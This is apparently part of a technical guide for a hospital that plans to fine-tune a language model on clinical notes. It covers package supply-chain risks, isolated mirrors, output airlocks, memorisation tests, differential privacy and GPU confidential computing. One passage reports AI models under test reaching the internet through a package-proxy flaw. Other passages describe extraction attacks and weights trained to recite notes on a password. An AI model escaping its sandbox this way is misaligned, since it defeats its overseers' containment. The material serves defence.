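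Larger samples also support waiting before installing new releases. Nesbitt (2026) cites a review by security engineer William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant. The XZ Utils attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor.

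Critics object that these reviews assume other people will keep installing new releases immediately. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that those people become unpaid testers, and that the malware is discovered because it hits them. insanitybit (2025) disputes Woodruff's percentages on similar grounds, arguing that nobody knows how attacks would unfold if everyone waited.

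The 2026 cases partly support them. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and according to Mozilla AI's account, the malware was discovered only because a bug in it crashed a machine. Without the bug, it might have gone undetected for days or weeks. The TanStack case is evidence against them, because an outside researcher found the malware within 20 minutes. PyPI also works with researchers who regularly scan new packages and have no reason to wait. If everyone else waits, attacks will probably last somewhat longer, though it's hard to say by how much.

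Waiting before adopting new releases is still far from universal. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had tried its waiting period, usually set to seven days. Since July, Dependabot has waited three days by default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

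Waiting also delays security fixes. *YUL* (2026) notes that an outdated package exposes a project to flaws that attackers already know and exploit. If the hospital waits seven days and imports packages once a month, a fix that just misses the cut-off arrives after about 37 days, and the average delay is about 22 days. With weekly imports, the longest delay falls to 14 days and the average to between 10 and 11.

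Dependabot avoids this delay by exempting security updates. The hospital can do the same, but an attacker who hijacks a project can publish malware labeled as a security fix, so someone should first check that a public advisory describes the flaw and read what changed in the code. The hospital can also exempt fewer updates than a company with a public website. If an attacker can exploit a flaw only by connecting to the program from the internet, the fix can wait for the next import. Fixes to the code that opens clinical notes or model files are needed sooner, because a malicious file could already be on its way in.

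### Proxy, mirror or prebuilt image

Researchers usually prefer a package proxy because it lets a job install new packages on demand. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that programs in the container where ChatGPT runs code had no general internet access, but pip and npm could still install packages through internal proxies.

A static package mirror holds only packages that staff have approved and copied in. A prebuilt image already contains all the software a job needs, so the job installs nothing.

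| | Package proxy | Static package mirror | Prebuilt image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | A new package takes seconds | A new package needs approval and an import | A new package needs approval, a rebuild and an import |
| Freshness | Newest release, unless the proxy enforces a wait | As of the last import | As of the last build |
| What malicious code can get in | Anything on the registry that the proxy's filters miss | Anything the reviewers missed | Anything the reviewers missed in that one image |
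| Route to the internet | Through the proxy | None | None |

In July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI reached the internet through a flaw in the package proxy they were allowed to use. It is better to fetch packages in advance and give the job a stored copy, because an attacker cannot reach the internet through a mirror that has no connection to it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that its high-risk jobs can now get internet content only from a service that provides stored copies. Other research jobs can fetch live content with case-by-case approval.

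Jobs should be able to read the mirror but not write to it, or a malicious package in one job could replace a file that the next job installs. Pip should use the mirror as its only source, which prevents the confusion over package names that affected PyTorch users in 2022.

Pip's documentation, in a copy that Debian distributes, presents hash checking as a labour-saving alternative to a private index of approved packages. This works on a connected server, where pip can download each file from PyPI and check it against its hash. Without a connection, the files have to be stored inside the isolated network, so the hospital needs both hash checking and a private index. The requirements file that lists the hashes does save some record-keeping, because its change history shows who approved each version and when.

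A prebuilt image suits the hospital's main training job, which runs the same software for days. Rebuilding the image for every small change is tedious, but container images consist of layers, which saves time. If PyTorch sits in a lower layer than the small packages, staff can update a small package without copying those 2.6 gigabytes again. A static mirror suits both researchers who are still trying out packages and an agent that needs various tools while it cleans the notes. If the hospital runs a proxy at all, the proxy should be on a separate network for experiments with artificial data.

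### Models and datasets that carry code

The public model that the hospital plans to fine-tune must also be downloaded, and some model files can run code. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and some instructions call named functions. An attacker can use such a call to run system commands as soon as someone loads the file, and the model may then work normally.

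Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default let a file call only a short list of functions while it loads. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw let a malicious file run code even with the option on.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. The file begins with a header that lists each block of weights by name, with its shape, number type and position. The rest is the numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. A bug in that program could still be dangerous, but the format leaves an attacker far fewer ways to attack. It does not protect against weights that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave.

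The hospital should download the safetensors version of its model and record the hash, as it does for packages. If only a pickle version exists, staff can convert it in a small VM with no network connection, then delete the VM. Some models also come with their own Python files, which Hugging Face's software runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The hospital should leave that setting off or review those files like any other package.

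The job's own checkpoints need the same care. Many training programs still save them with pickle, so a malicious package in one job could plant code in a checkpoint that runs when a later job loads it. Safetensors can instead store the weights and the optimiser's running averages, with the remaining settings, such as the step number, in a plain text file.

Datasets can carry code too, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Some older datasets come with a Python script that loads them, and even a file that contains only data can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. If the hospital adds a public medical dataset to its notes, staff should first convert the dataset to a plain format, such as JSON, in a small VM with no network connection and no access to the notes.

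## Bringing data in, letting results out, and controlling who logs in

The clinical notes need a route into the training network, as the software did, and the staff who work on them need a way to log in. Notes can also leave by either route. In April 2026 UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, learned of three listings offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank (2026) reports that in two of the three cases, someone outside the approved project had got in through a registered researcher's account. The cloud platform let researchers download their results without checking what the files contained, so participants' records could be downloaded too. The data didn't include names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought it.

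### Preparing the notes and moving them in

Hospital staff first remove identifiers, such as names, addresses and patient numbers. In a table this mostly means deleting columns, but in clinical notes the identifiers are scattered through the sentences, so a program has to find them. If each note contains five identifiers, a program that catches 99% of them leaves 100,000 identifiers in the two million notes.

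Even if a program removes every name from a clinical note, other details may identify the patient, such as being a lighthouse keeper with a rare cancer. UK Biobank treats rare occupations and the free text of clinical notes as indirectly identifying, and withholds both from researchers. The hospital can't withhold free text because it wants to train on it. It should still remove the identifying details it can, since a model can't memorise a name that isn't in its training data, but it must treat the cleaned notes as patient data.

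The notes are then sent over an encrypted link, or on an encrypted disk if the network has no such link. *secd*, the guide to a secure cluster at KTH, a Swedish university, tells researchers to book a time slot and bring their dataset on a portable drive.

A data key encrypts the stored notes, and a separate key service encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves the service. When the training job starts, it sends the encrypted data key to the service with proof of its identity. The service checks that the job is allowed to read the notes, then decrypts the data key and sends it back. Some services also require an attestation report before decrypting the key. Storage administrators can therefore copy the files but not read them, and key administrators have no access to the files.

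The job should identify itself with a credential that expires after about an hour, so that nobody can use a copy found in an old log. The cluster renews the credential while the job runs. A malicious package inside the running job could still use it, so the credential should permit only reading the notes and writing to one results folder.

When the project ends, the hospital has to delete the notes, including forgotten copies in backups. Destroying the data key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, but doesn't affect checkpoints, logs or temporary files stored under other keys. KTH's cluster, for instance, lets researchers keep the results of slow calculations between runs, which leaves behind data derived from the records. Copies outside the facility are a bigger problem. UK Biobank let many researchers download data to their own systems until mid-2024, and it now has to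 get those copies deleted and audit the deletions.

### Logging in

A firewall can't tell whether the person using an account is its owner. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee makes it harder to borrow accounts on its supercomputers. According to OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, the user guide from the laboratory's computing centre, each person has a separate account for every protected project. They log in with a PIN and a fob that generates one-time codes, and only from internet addresses that the centre has approved. A colleague at an approved address could still log in with a borrowed fob and PIN. A fingerprint reader on a laptop assigned to one person would make this harder.

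The hospital should own and manage those laptops, because malware on a personal computer can record whatever appears on its screen. Staff work through a remote desktop, which keeps the programs and notes on a server inside the training network and sends the laptop only a picture of the screen. Administrators turn off copy and paste, file transfer and printing between the server and the laptop.

A phone camera gets around all of this. Someone who photographs one note every five seconds would need about 2,800 hours to copy the whole collection, but could photograph 720 notes in an hour. OpenSAFELY, a service for research on English GP records, relies on its users to follow the rules in its *Requesting release of research outputs*, which forbid them to transcribe unreleased results, share their screens or let anyone look over their shoulder.

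Few staff need permanent permission to read notes. An engineer who has to repair a broken file can request four hours of access to it, give a reason, and have someone from another team approve the request. Exports and firewall changes could require two approvers. This works only if approvers read the requests. If fifty arrive a day, they probably won't, so routine work should need no special access.

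The hospital should also record who connected, which files they opened and which commands they ran. Recordings of administrators' screens will show patient text, so they should stay inside the protected network, in storage that those administrators can't edit. An AI agent needs its own account, because if it uses a researcher's, nobody reading the records can tell which of them opened a file.

### Sending the code to the data

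OpenSAFELY avoids much of this by keeping researchers away from the records. Researchers write their analysis on their own computers and test it on randomly generated dummy data, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that helps run the service. They publish the code on GitHub and submit it to OpenSAFELY, which runs it in the data centre where the records are already stored. A public dashboard shows who requested each job and what it did. Researchers then view summary results and log files inside the secure environment.

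The hospital can debug its training job in much the same way. Staff write a few thousand artificial notes with the faults that real ones have, such as empty fields, impossible dates and pages of pasted laboratory results. Most crashes will then happen before the job has touched a real note. For the rest, the program should report where it failed without printing what it was reading:

```text
Unsafe:  bad date in "Mrs Ada Example, seen 31/02/2026 with chest pain"
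Safer:   bad date, record 48213, character 27, clean.py line 112
```

An engineer with temporary access can look up record 48213 through the remote desktop, write an artificial note with the same fault, and fix the code outside the network. The safer message takes some effort to arrange because third-party packages write their own error messages. The hospital should therefore keep full logs inside the network and release only a short list of fields, such as the step number, training speed and average error.

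OpenSAFELY releases error logs only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the researcher has to make a copy of the log and delete from it all data that the reader doesn't need.

### Checking a table

The output check, often called an airlock, is where someone decides whether a result may leave. At OpenSAFELY, researchers describe each file and the steps they took to protect patients. The system limits files to 16 megabytes and tables to 5,000 rows, and at least two trained people review each request. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes and that researchers get most answers within seven days.

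Checkers look for small groups first. HIC, a Scottish facility, requires every group to have at least five people and smaller counts to be replaced with "<5" (*Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*). Two tables that are harmless separately can still identify someone when compared. If one shows 12 patients with a disease and another, which leaves out a single village, shows 11, the village has one patient. Rounding both counts to the nearest five makes each 10 and hides the difference.

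Software can do part of this work. DARE UK (2026), a programme that develops tools for TREs, describes a trial in the east of England of a tool called SACRO. It made checks of routine statistics more consistent, but complex outputs still needed a person. UK Biobank closed its platform after the April incident and decided not to reopen it without an output check. That check will probably be manual until an automated system arrives in early 2027. By December the platform was reopening in stages, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

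### Why a checkpoint is harder to check

The hospital's finished model takes up 16 gigabytes, a thousand times OpenSAFELY's limit. A checker would need about 250 years to read its 8 billion numbers at one per second, and would learn nothing about the patients because no number means anything by itself.

A dishonest insider could hide the hospital's notes in the model's weights. The two least significant bits of each weight barely affect the model, and across 8 billion weights they hold 2 gigabytes. The notes would fit if they compressed to a third of their size, as ordinary text usually does. Checkers can scramble those bits before release, which should do the model little harm. Scrambling destroys data hidden this way, but it does not stop someone from deliberately training the model to recite notes when given a password.

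A model trained without any intent to leak data can still leak it, because training rewards the model for predicting the notes, and memorising a note is one way to predict it. In an extraction attack, someone gives the model the opening words of a note, collects thousands of continuations and looks for details too specific to be invented. A membership inference attack tests only whether a particular note was in the training data, but that alone can be sensitive if every note came from, say, an HIV clinic. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the note and compares this with a model that never saw it. Here the attacker can use the public model that the hospital started from. The attacker also needs some similar notes from outside the training data, because fine-tuning improves the model's predictions of clinical notes in general.

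The hospital can test for memorisation before it releases anything. Suppose staff plant 1,000 made-up sentences in the training data, each giving an imaginary patient a random four-digit code. After training, they have the model rank all 10,000 possible codes for each sentence. By chance, the right code would come first about once in 10,000 sentences. If it comes first in 40 of the 1,000, the model has memorised around 4% of the planted codes. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and clinicians copy text from one note to the next, so staff should plant some sentences once and others ten times. Removing duplicates before training also reduces memorisation. A clean result is only modest reassurance, since a stronger attack might find memorised text that this test missed.

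Tools for such checks exist but are not yet easy to use. In the same English trial, staff tried SACRO-ML, which assesses the privacy risk of trained models, and reported long running times, a complicated set-up and little indication of progress. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls disclosure checking of models "very much a specialist activity". *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, spreads the work over six phases of a project, starting with its design. Starting early makes sense because two useful precautions, removing duplicates and planting test sentences, are impossible once training has finished.

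### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Testing looks for leaks that someone has thought of. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack on the model can reveal about one person. Imagine two training runs that differ only in whether they include one patient's notes. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

Pr[the run with the notes ends in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the run without them ends in S] + δ

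and the same holds with the two runs swapped. A small ε (epsilon) means that the patient's notes hardly affect which model comes out. The term δ (delta) allows a small chance that the limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of patients.

If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in the data, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. This limit is 73% with ε = 1. With ε = 8, a value that developers of language models often accept, it is 99.97%, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, so training with ε = 8 may still reduce leakage a good deal, but the hospital would be relying on experience instead of the guarantee.

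In the usual method, the GPUs calculate each note's proposed weight change separately at every training step, shrink any change larger than a fixed size C, add the changes together, and then add random noise in proportion to C. The size limit keeps any single note from changing the model much, and the noise hides the small effect it still has.

Handling each note separately takes extra memory and time, and the noise makes the model less accurate. The combined change from a batch of 1,000 notes has a length of at most 1,000C. If the noise on each weight has a typical size of C, its total length across 8 billion weights is about 89,000C (C times the square root of 8 billion). The noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels out over time, so the model still learns, but more slowly. Fine-tuning only 10 million added weights, a common shortcut, cuts the noise to about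 3,200C. The model loses the most accuracy on rare diseases, because the noise is meant to hide patterns that appear in only a few patients' notes.

The hospital also has to decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single notes at ε = 1, a patient with 30 notes has a guarantee of only ε = 30. To protect patients, the program must group each patient's notes before it limits their combined effect on the model. The guarantee does not protect the notes while the job is running.

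### Who may keep or share the weights

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has one of the clearest rules on models trained with controlled-access human genomic data, which it supplies only to researchers for projects it has approved. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on such data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Approved users need NIH's permission to train one. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They may not paste the data into public AI tools. NIH describes the restrictions as temporary, until it issues further guidance.

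Other custodians set different rules. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, bars neural networks and language models, citing computing costs, the difficulty of checking outputs, privacy and the views of patients and GPs. UK LLC, a British TRE that links long-running health studies, let researchers bring in pre-trained models in December 2025 but had withdrawn that permission by May 2026 (UK LLC, 2026). UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* is more permissive, but it requires researchers to return the weights to UK Biobank so that others can use them.

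| Custodian | Training a neural network | Taking the weights out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | Only with exceptional written permission | No; exceptions are for work whose outputs stay inside |
| UK LLC | Yes, with approval, but no pre-trained model may come in | Never |
| NIH, controlled-access genomic data | Yes, with approval | Only to approved collaborators, with deletion when the project closes |
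| UK Biobank | Yes | Yes, unless the model could reproduce data about individual participants |

Custodians mainly fear that a release can't be undone. A facility can close a leaky web page, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and attacks on them will improve. UK LLC (2025) said it banned exports because participants' data could be embedded in the weights. Some objections would remain even if nothing leaked. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), from the British patient-privacy group medConfidential, complains that a flagship project trained a model on patient records without evidence of success, and that researchers are working around patients' choices. If a patient opts out after training, deleting their notes doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them.

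Researchers need the weights to test models at other sites and to check published results. A model that predicts well at one hospital may fail at another, and testing it there requires moving either the model or the second hospital's data. If NIH's rule forces a team to delete its model, anyone who doubts the published result has to get approval for the data and train the model again. In response to a draft policy on controlled-access data, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments. It also warned that prescriptive security standards would burden institutions with few resources.

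UK Biobank's test is reasonable in principle, because a model that outputs a single risk score gives an attacker much less information than one that writes text. But the test leaves the decision to the researcher, who usually wants to publish. An independent checker who had the planted-sentence results would be better able to judge.

A discharge-letter model would have trouble passing that test, since its purpose is to write text like the notes. Instead of publishing the model, the hospital can run it on its own network for clinicians who already have access to patient records, and log their requests. This removes the risk from outside attackers, but a clinician might still prompt the model into revealing information about a patient they have no reason to look up. The hospital could give outside researchers the training code and test results, or let them apply to send their own test cases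 to the model inside the hospital.

### Protected data on supercomputers

Most TREs have few GPUs, which limits model training even where it is permitted. Oak Ridge lets projects with protected data use Frontier, a supercomputer with more than 37,000 GPUs, under a security framework called CITADEL. The laboratory first designed CITADEL for health records from a US Department of Veterans Affairs research programme.

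Researchers log in to separate machines that have no internet access and submit jobs to a separate queue. Frontier then restarts the servers selected for the job and loads a system that can reach only the protected file system, called Arx. It restarts them again after the job. This delays the job slightly, but the laboratory doesn't have to set aside GPUs that would often sit idle.

For software that can't be built without internet access, OLCF can create a partner project on the ordinary side of Frontier, with a folder that researchers can write to from there but only read from inside CITADEL. Researchers can therefore use the folder to bring software in but not to take patient records out. Data enters and leaves through dedicated transfer servers that users can't log in to. The guide doesn't describe an airlock for results, so a data owner who wants one would have to write it into the project's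 terms.

Britain's FRIDGE project extends an existing TRE into part of a supercomputer. *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes three steps. First, the supercomputer's owner cuts a group of servers off from the internet and from the rest of the machine. The TRE's staff then take control of those servers and set them up under their own rules. Finally, they open an encrypted tunnel between the two sites, and the servers can communicate only through it. Results return to the home TRE, which applies its usual output check.

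Inside the supercomputer, the design uses two networks, each with its own Kubernetes cluster. One handles connections from the TRE, and the other holds the data and runs the jobs, which have read-only access to their input files. A flaw in the registry that supplies container images could open a route for getting data out, because the registry sits on the first network and, as with Azure's network-isolated clusters, can fetch images from public sites. The Alan Turing Institute, which leads the project, is therefore a little too confident in saying that even an attacker who escaped a container would have no such route.

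By July 2026 the project had set up FRIDGE on both of the UK's national AI supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,444 GPUs, according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), and Dawn in Cambridge opened with 1,024. All users share these GPUs. One standard route gives small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to the University of Cambridge. The hospital's three-day job on four GPUs would use 288 GPU-hours. O'Reilly lists fitting sensitive projects into the national allocation process as one of the unsolved problems.

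DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE*, a 12-month follow-on, has £487,300 to test the approach on heart scans, breast cancer pathology and brain scans, using data from UK Biobank and King's College London. It will also build in SACRO-ML's checks on trained models. The Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE Lifecycle and Data Flow* requires that the data's owner be guaranteed, when a project finishes, that the sensitive data is gone or unrecoverable.

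Until then, the data's owner has to trust the supercomputer's owner. The hosting agreement forbids the host to look inside the isolated servers, but O'Reilly acknowledges that the host's staff could break the agreement and that this risk may rule out highly sensitive data. A successor project called TRUSTEE is testing whether confidential computing can block the host's access.

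## How confidential computing protects data in use on CPUs and GPUs

Disk and network encryption leave the hospital's notes readable in main memory during training, where a host administrator can copy them through the hypervisor. Confidential computing uses hardware to block that copying, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the administrator's promise not to look. It also lets the hospital check remotely that the protection is on before releasing any notes.

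### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential computing takes place in a hardware-protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On AI servers, the TEE is usually a confidential VM, whose memory the hypervisor can't read. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM has its own temporary encryption key. A circuit in the CPU encrypts data as the VM writes it to private memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. The training program therefore works with unencrypted data, but an administrator who copies the memory gets encrypted bytes. NVIDIA recommends AMD's SEV-SNP over the older SEV, which offers weaker protection against a hypervisor that alters memory.

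The trusted boundary excludes the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the disks, the network adapters and the operator's staff. It contains the CPU and everything that runs in the VM, including its kernel, NVIDIA's driver and every package the hospital installed. The hospital also has to trust the chip makers. This is a significant concession because much of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to intercept traffic between the driver and the chip to work out parts of the design.

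Confidential computing doesn't protect availability, so the operator can still switch the server off. It is meant to withstand someone who taps the wires between chips, but not someone who cuts open a chip's packaging to probe the inside.

A confidential VM alone isn't enough for training, because its protection stops at the CPU, and the GPU also needs readable data. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its GPUs with Hopper, the generation after the A100, so the hospital's eight A100s can't use it.

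### Starting a protected job

Suppose the hospital rents a server with a newer GPU. The hospital builds a VM image containing an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and the training container, and records the hashes that this software should produce. It encrypts the notes with a data key, uploads them with the image, and keeps the key on its own machine.

When the VM starts, the CPU and the VM's firmware hash the software as it loads. These hashes are the VM's measurements. The CPU can later sign a report of them with a key that traces back to Intel or AMD, and the operator has no copy of that key.

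The GPU also has to enter its protected mode, which takes effect at the next reset after the operator turns it on. The GPU then loads only firmware signed by NVIDIA and blocks the host from most of its memory. Gu and colleagues tested this restriction on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by reading all 4.2 million addresses in its control area from the host. About 8% of them returned data in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042, or 0.02%, in protected mode. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of those 1,042 addresses do, so outsiders can't tell whether they matter for security.

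According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the mode also closes some less obvious routes. It disables the port engineers use to debug the chip and limits the server's remote-management processor to basic information about the card's health. It also turns off performance counters, because they can reveal what a program is doing. Engineers can turn the counters back on in a special developer mode, which the hospital should use only with artificial notes.

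Next, the driver in the VM and the firmware on the GPU set up temporary session keys for the messages between them. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own secret number with a value from the other side and both arrive at the same result. Someone who records the whole exchange can't calculate that result. On the H100, the software derives 44 keys from this shared result, with different keys for each direction and each type of traffic.

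A program called a verifier then checks the two attestation reports. The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or settings. The GPU signs the report with a key derived partly from a secret burned into the chip at the factory. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. It should also send a fresh random number for each report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

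The last step is to release the key that decrypts the data. According to an NVIDIA blog post, a key service in NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers sends this key into protected memory only after attestation succeeds. The operator carries the messages between the VM and the service, so the VM needs a way to receive the key privately. It can create a new key pair and include the public key in its signed report. The service then encrypts the data key with that public key, so only the VM can decrypt it.

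The hospital's key service should require both the CPU and GPU reports. Software inside the VM marks the GPU as ready for work, so a tampered VM could skip the GPU check. The CPU report reveals the tampering.

This checking is awkward on a network with no internet connection, because the standard GPU verifier contacts NVIDIA's online services to get reference values and check for revoked certificates. The hospital could put those services on its allowlist, but it would be safer for the VM to pass its reports to a verifier that runs outside the training network and never needs to see the notes.

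### When one measurement is wrong

Imagine that a dishonest administrator adds a line to the VM's start-up script that copies the notes to an unencrypted disk. Everything else is as the hospital left it. The verifier's results might look like this, with shortened, made-up values:

```text
Component         Expected       Reported       Result
VM firmware       9b74c989...    9b74c989...    match
VM software       2cf24dba...    185f8db3...    MISMATCH
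GPU firmware      486ea462...    486ea462...    match

Decision: do not release the data key
```

The altered VM may run, but it never gets the key, so the administrator has a working copy of the hospital's software that can't decrypt the notes on the disk. Changing the script back after the VM has started doesn't help, because the measurement records what loaded at the start.

Most mismatches will have more ordinary causes. A routine update to the GPU's firmware also changes a hash, and if nobody has approved the new value, the hospital's job won't restart after the operator's maintenance. Staff have to approve new values before each update. They also have to withdraw old values when a security flaw is found, or an operator could install an old, vulnerable version and still pass the check.

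The measurements can also cover less than people expect. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own product, a version of Kubernetes that runs each server's containers inside a confidential VM. Kubernetes starts the containers after the VM has booted, so the VM's measurements don't include them. Two different containers on the same server would produce the same report, so one could request the other's secrets. To prevent this, the company ties each secret to an exact container image and its startup options. A container with a different image or different options can get the encrypted files but not the key.

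The hospital can avoid the problem by building its one training container into the measured VM image, but it would then have to measure the whole image again whenever a package changes.

A valid attestation report, like the signature on a container image, doesn't show that the software is harmless. Researchers have also forged reports after tampering with server hardware, so attestation works best when guards and locks also protect the servers.

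### A batch's journey to the GPU

Once the training program has the data key, it decrypts the notes inside the VM. A batch of 64 notes is about 45,000 tokens, or 360 kilobytes at 8 bytes per token.

On an ordinary server, the GPU would fetch the batch straight from main memory. In a confidential VM, devices can reach only the pages the VM has marked as shared, and the batch is in private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the batch with a session key and puts the result in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the GPU can read. The host can read the buffer too, but the data in it is encrypted.

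The GPU copies the data across the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, then checks it and decrypts it into its protected memory. The GPU then works at nearly full speed, because its main memory isn't encrypted. That memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no exposed wires to tap, and the GPU's firewall blocks the host from accessing it.

Results return the same way, but the VM has to encrypt checkpoints again before saving them, because the disk belongs to the operator. The hospital has to set up this encryption itself, since confidential computing doesn't encrypt files or network traffic automatically.

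Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, observed these transfers on a server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, but this part of their study is a simple count. Moving about 8 gigabytes from the GPU back to the CPU took 17,505 decryption calls, or roughly half a megabyte per call. At that size, one piece would hold the hospital's whole batch, while loading the 16-gigabyte public model would take about 31,000 pieces. They also found that NVIDIA's driver manages its own bounce buffers, and that Linux's general-purpose bounce buffer carried only disk and network traffic on this system.

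The commands that start GPU kernels also go through protected channels. A training step can involve thousands of these commands, which is one reason confidential computing slows some jobs more than others.

### What AES-GCM hides and what it detects

AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method that also detects tampering, protects data in the bounce buffer. AES turns a key and a message counter into a stream of random-looking bits. The sender flips each data bit that lines up with a 1 in the stream. The receiver uses the same key and counter to produce the same stream and flip those bits back.

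```text
                  Message 1    Message 2
Data              0110         0110
AES stream        1010         0011
Encrypted data    1100         0101
```

The two messages contain the same data but look different once encrypted, because the counter has changed. Someone watching the bounce buffer can't tell that the hospital has sent the same note twice.

The counter must never repeat under the same key. If it did, two messages would use the same stream, and an attacker could combine the encrypted messages to cancel out the stream and learn how the original data differs. NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the counter can run out.

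Encryption by itself doesn't prevent tampering. If an attacker changes the first encrypted bit of message 1, so that 1100 becomes 0100, the receiver decrypts it to 1110, which differs from the original data in exactly one bit. An attacker who knows where a number sits in a message can therefore choose which of its bits to flip. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that tampering with encrypted traffic is very unlikely to have a predictable result, but that claim is too strong for this kind of encryption.

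The "GCM" part lets the receiver detect altered data by adding a tag, a short code calculated from the key and the encrypted data. The receiver recalculates the tag and, if the two don't match, reports an error and rejects the data. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for altered data.

The counter lets the receiver detect repeated messages. Suppose the operator records message 1 and sends it again later. The receiver keeps its own count, which is now at message 3, so the old tag fails verification. This prevents the operator from secretly training the model on the same batch repeatedly by replaying it.

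AES-GCM doesn't hide the size or timing of transfers, so an operator could probably work out when training started, roughly how large the model is and how often the job saves a checkpoint. Gu and colleagues also found that some of the information the driver uses to manage its messages was unencrypted, though the contents of the messages were protected.

### Sending weight changes between GPUs

All-reduce traffic can reveal training text, so it needs protection too. Inside a server, it travels over NVLink through shared switch chips. NVIDIA's last two GPU generations protect it very differently.

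On Hopper, the mode NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs and all four switches. The bounce buffer still protects traffic to and from the CPU. Traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, which NVIDIA says improves performance, but someone who managed to tap an NVLink connection inside the server could read it. The switches handle readable data, so they are inside the trusted boundary, and attestation covers them as well as the GPUs.

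Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. The sending GPU encrypts its weight changes, the switch forwards them without being able to read them, and the receiving GPU decrypts them. Verma and Drean (2026) point out in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that this moves the switch outside the trusted boundary. The hospital then has fewer chips to trust, and anyone tapping the link gets only encrypted data.

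The drawback of Blackwell's approach is that the switch can't add up the GPUs' numbers, because it can't read them. Suppose four GPUs compute changes of 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2 to the same weight. On Hopper, the switch can add these and send the total, 0.4, to every GPU. In Blackwell's confidential mode, the GPUs have to pass encrypted partial sums among themselves. If they do this in a ring, each GPU sends about 24 gigabytes per training step to combine the hospital's 16 gigabytes of changes.

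Because Hopper requires all eight linked GPUs to go to the same confidential VM, the hospital's two teams also can't each have a VM with four linked GPUs. They could take turns using the whole server or work with single GPUs. Blackwell allows up to eight GPUs in a confidential VM, so smaller groups are possible, though the hospital should check which sizes its provider offers.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
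|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer on systems tested in 2026 | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted inside a fenced group | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs protected together | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight in a server | 72 in a rack |
| Protected CPU | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA's Vera |

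### What Rubin adds

Rubin, NVIDIA's third generation with confidential computing, extends the protected area from one server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 of its own Vera CPUs and the links between them. A job that needs more than eight GPUs could then spread across the rack without sending its weight changes over an ordinary network. The hospital's 8-billion-weight model doesn't need this, but a model a hundred times larger would.

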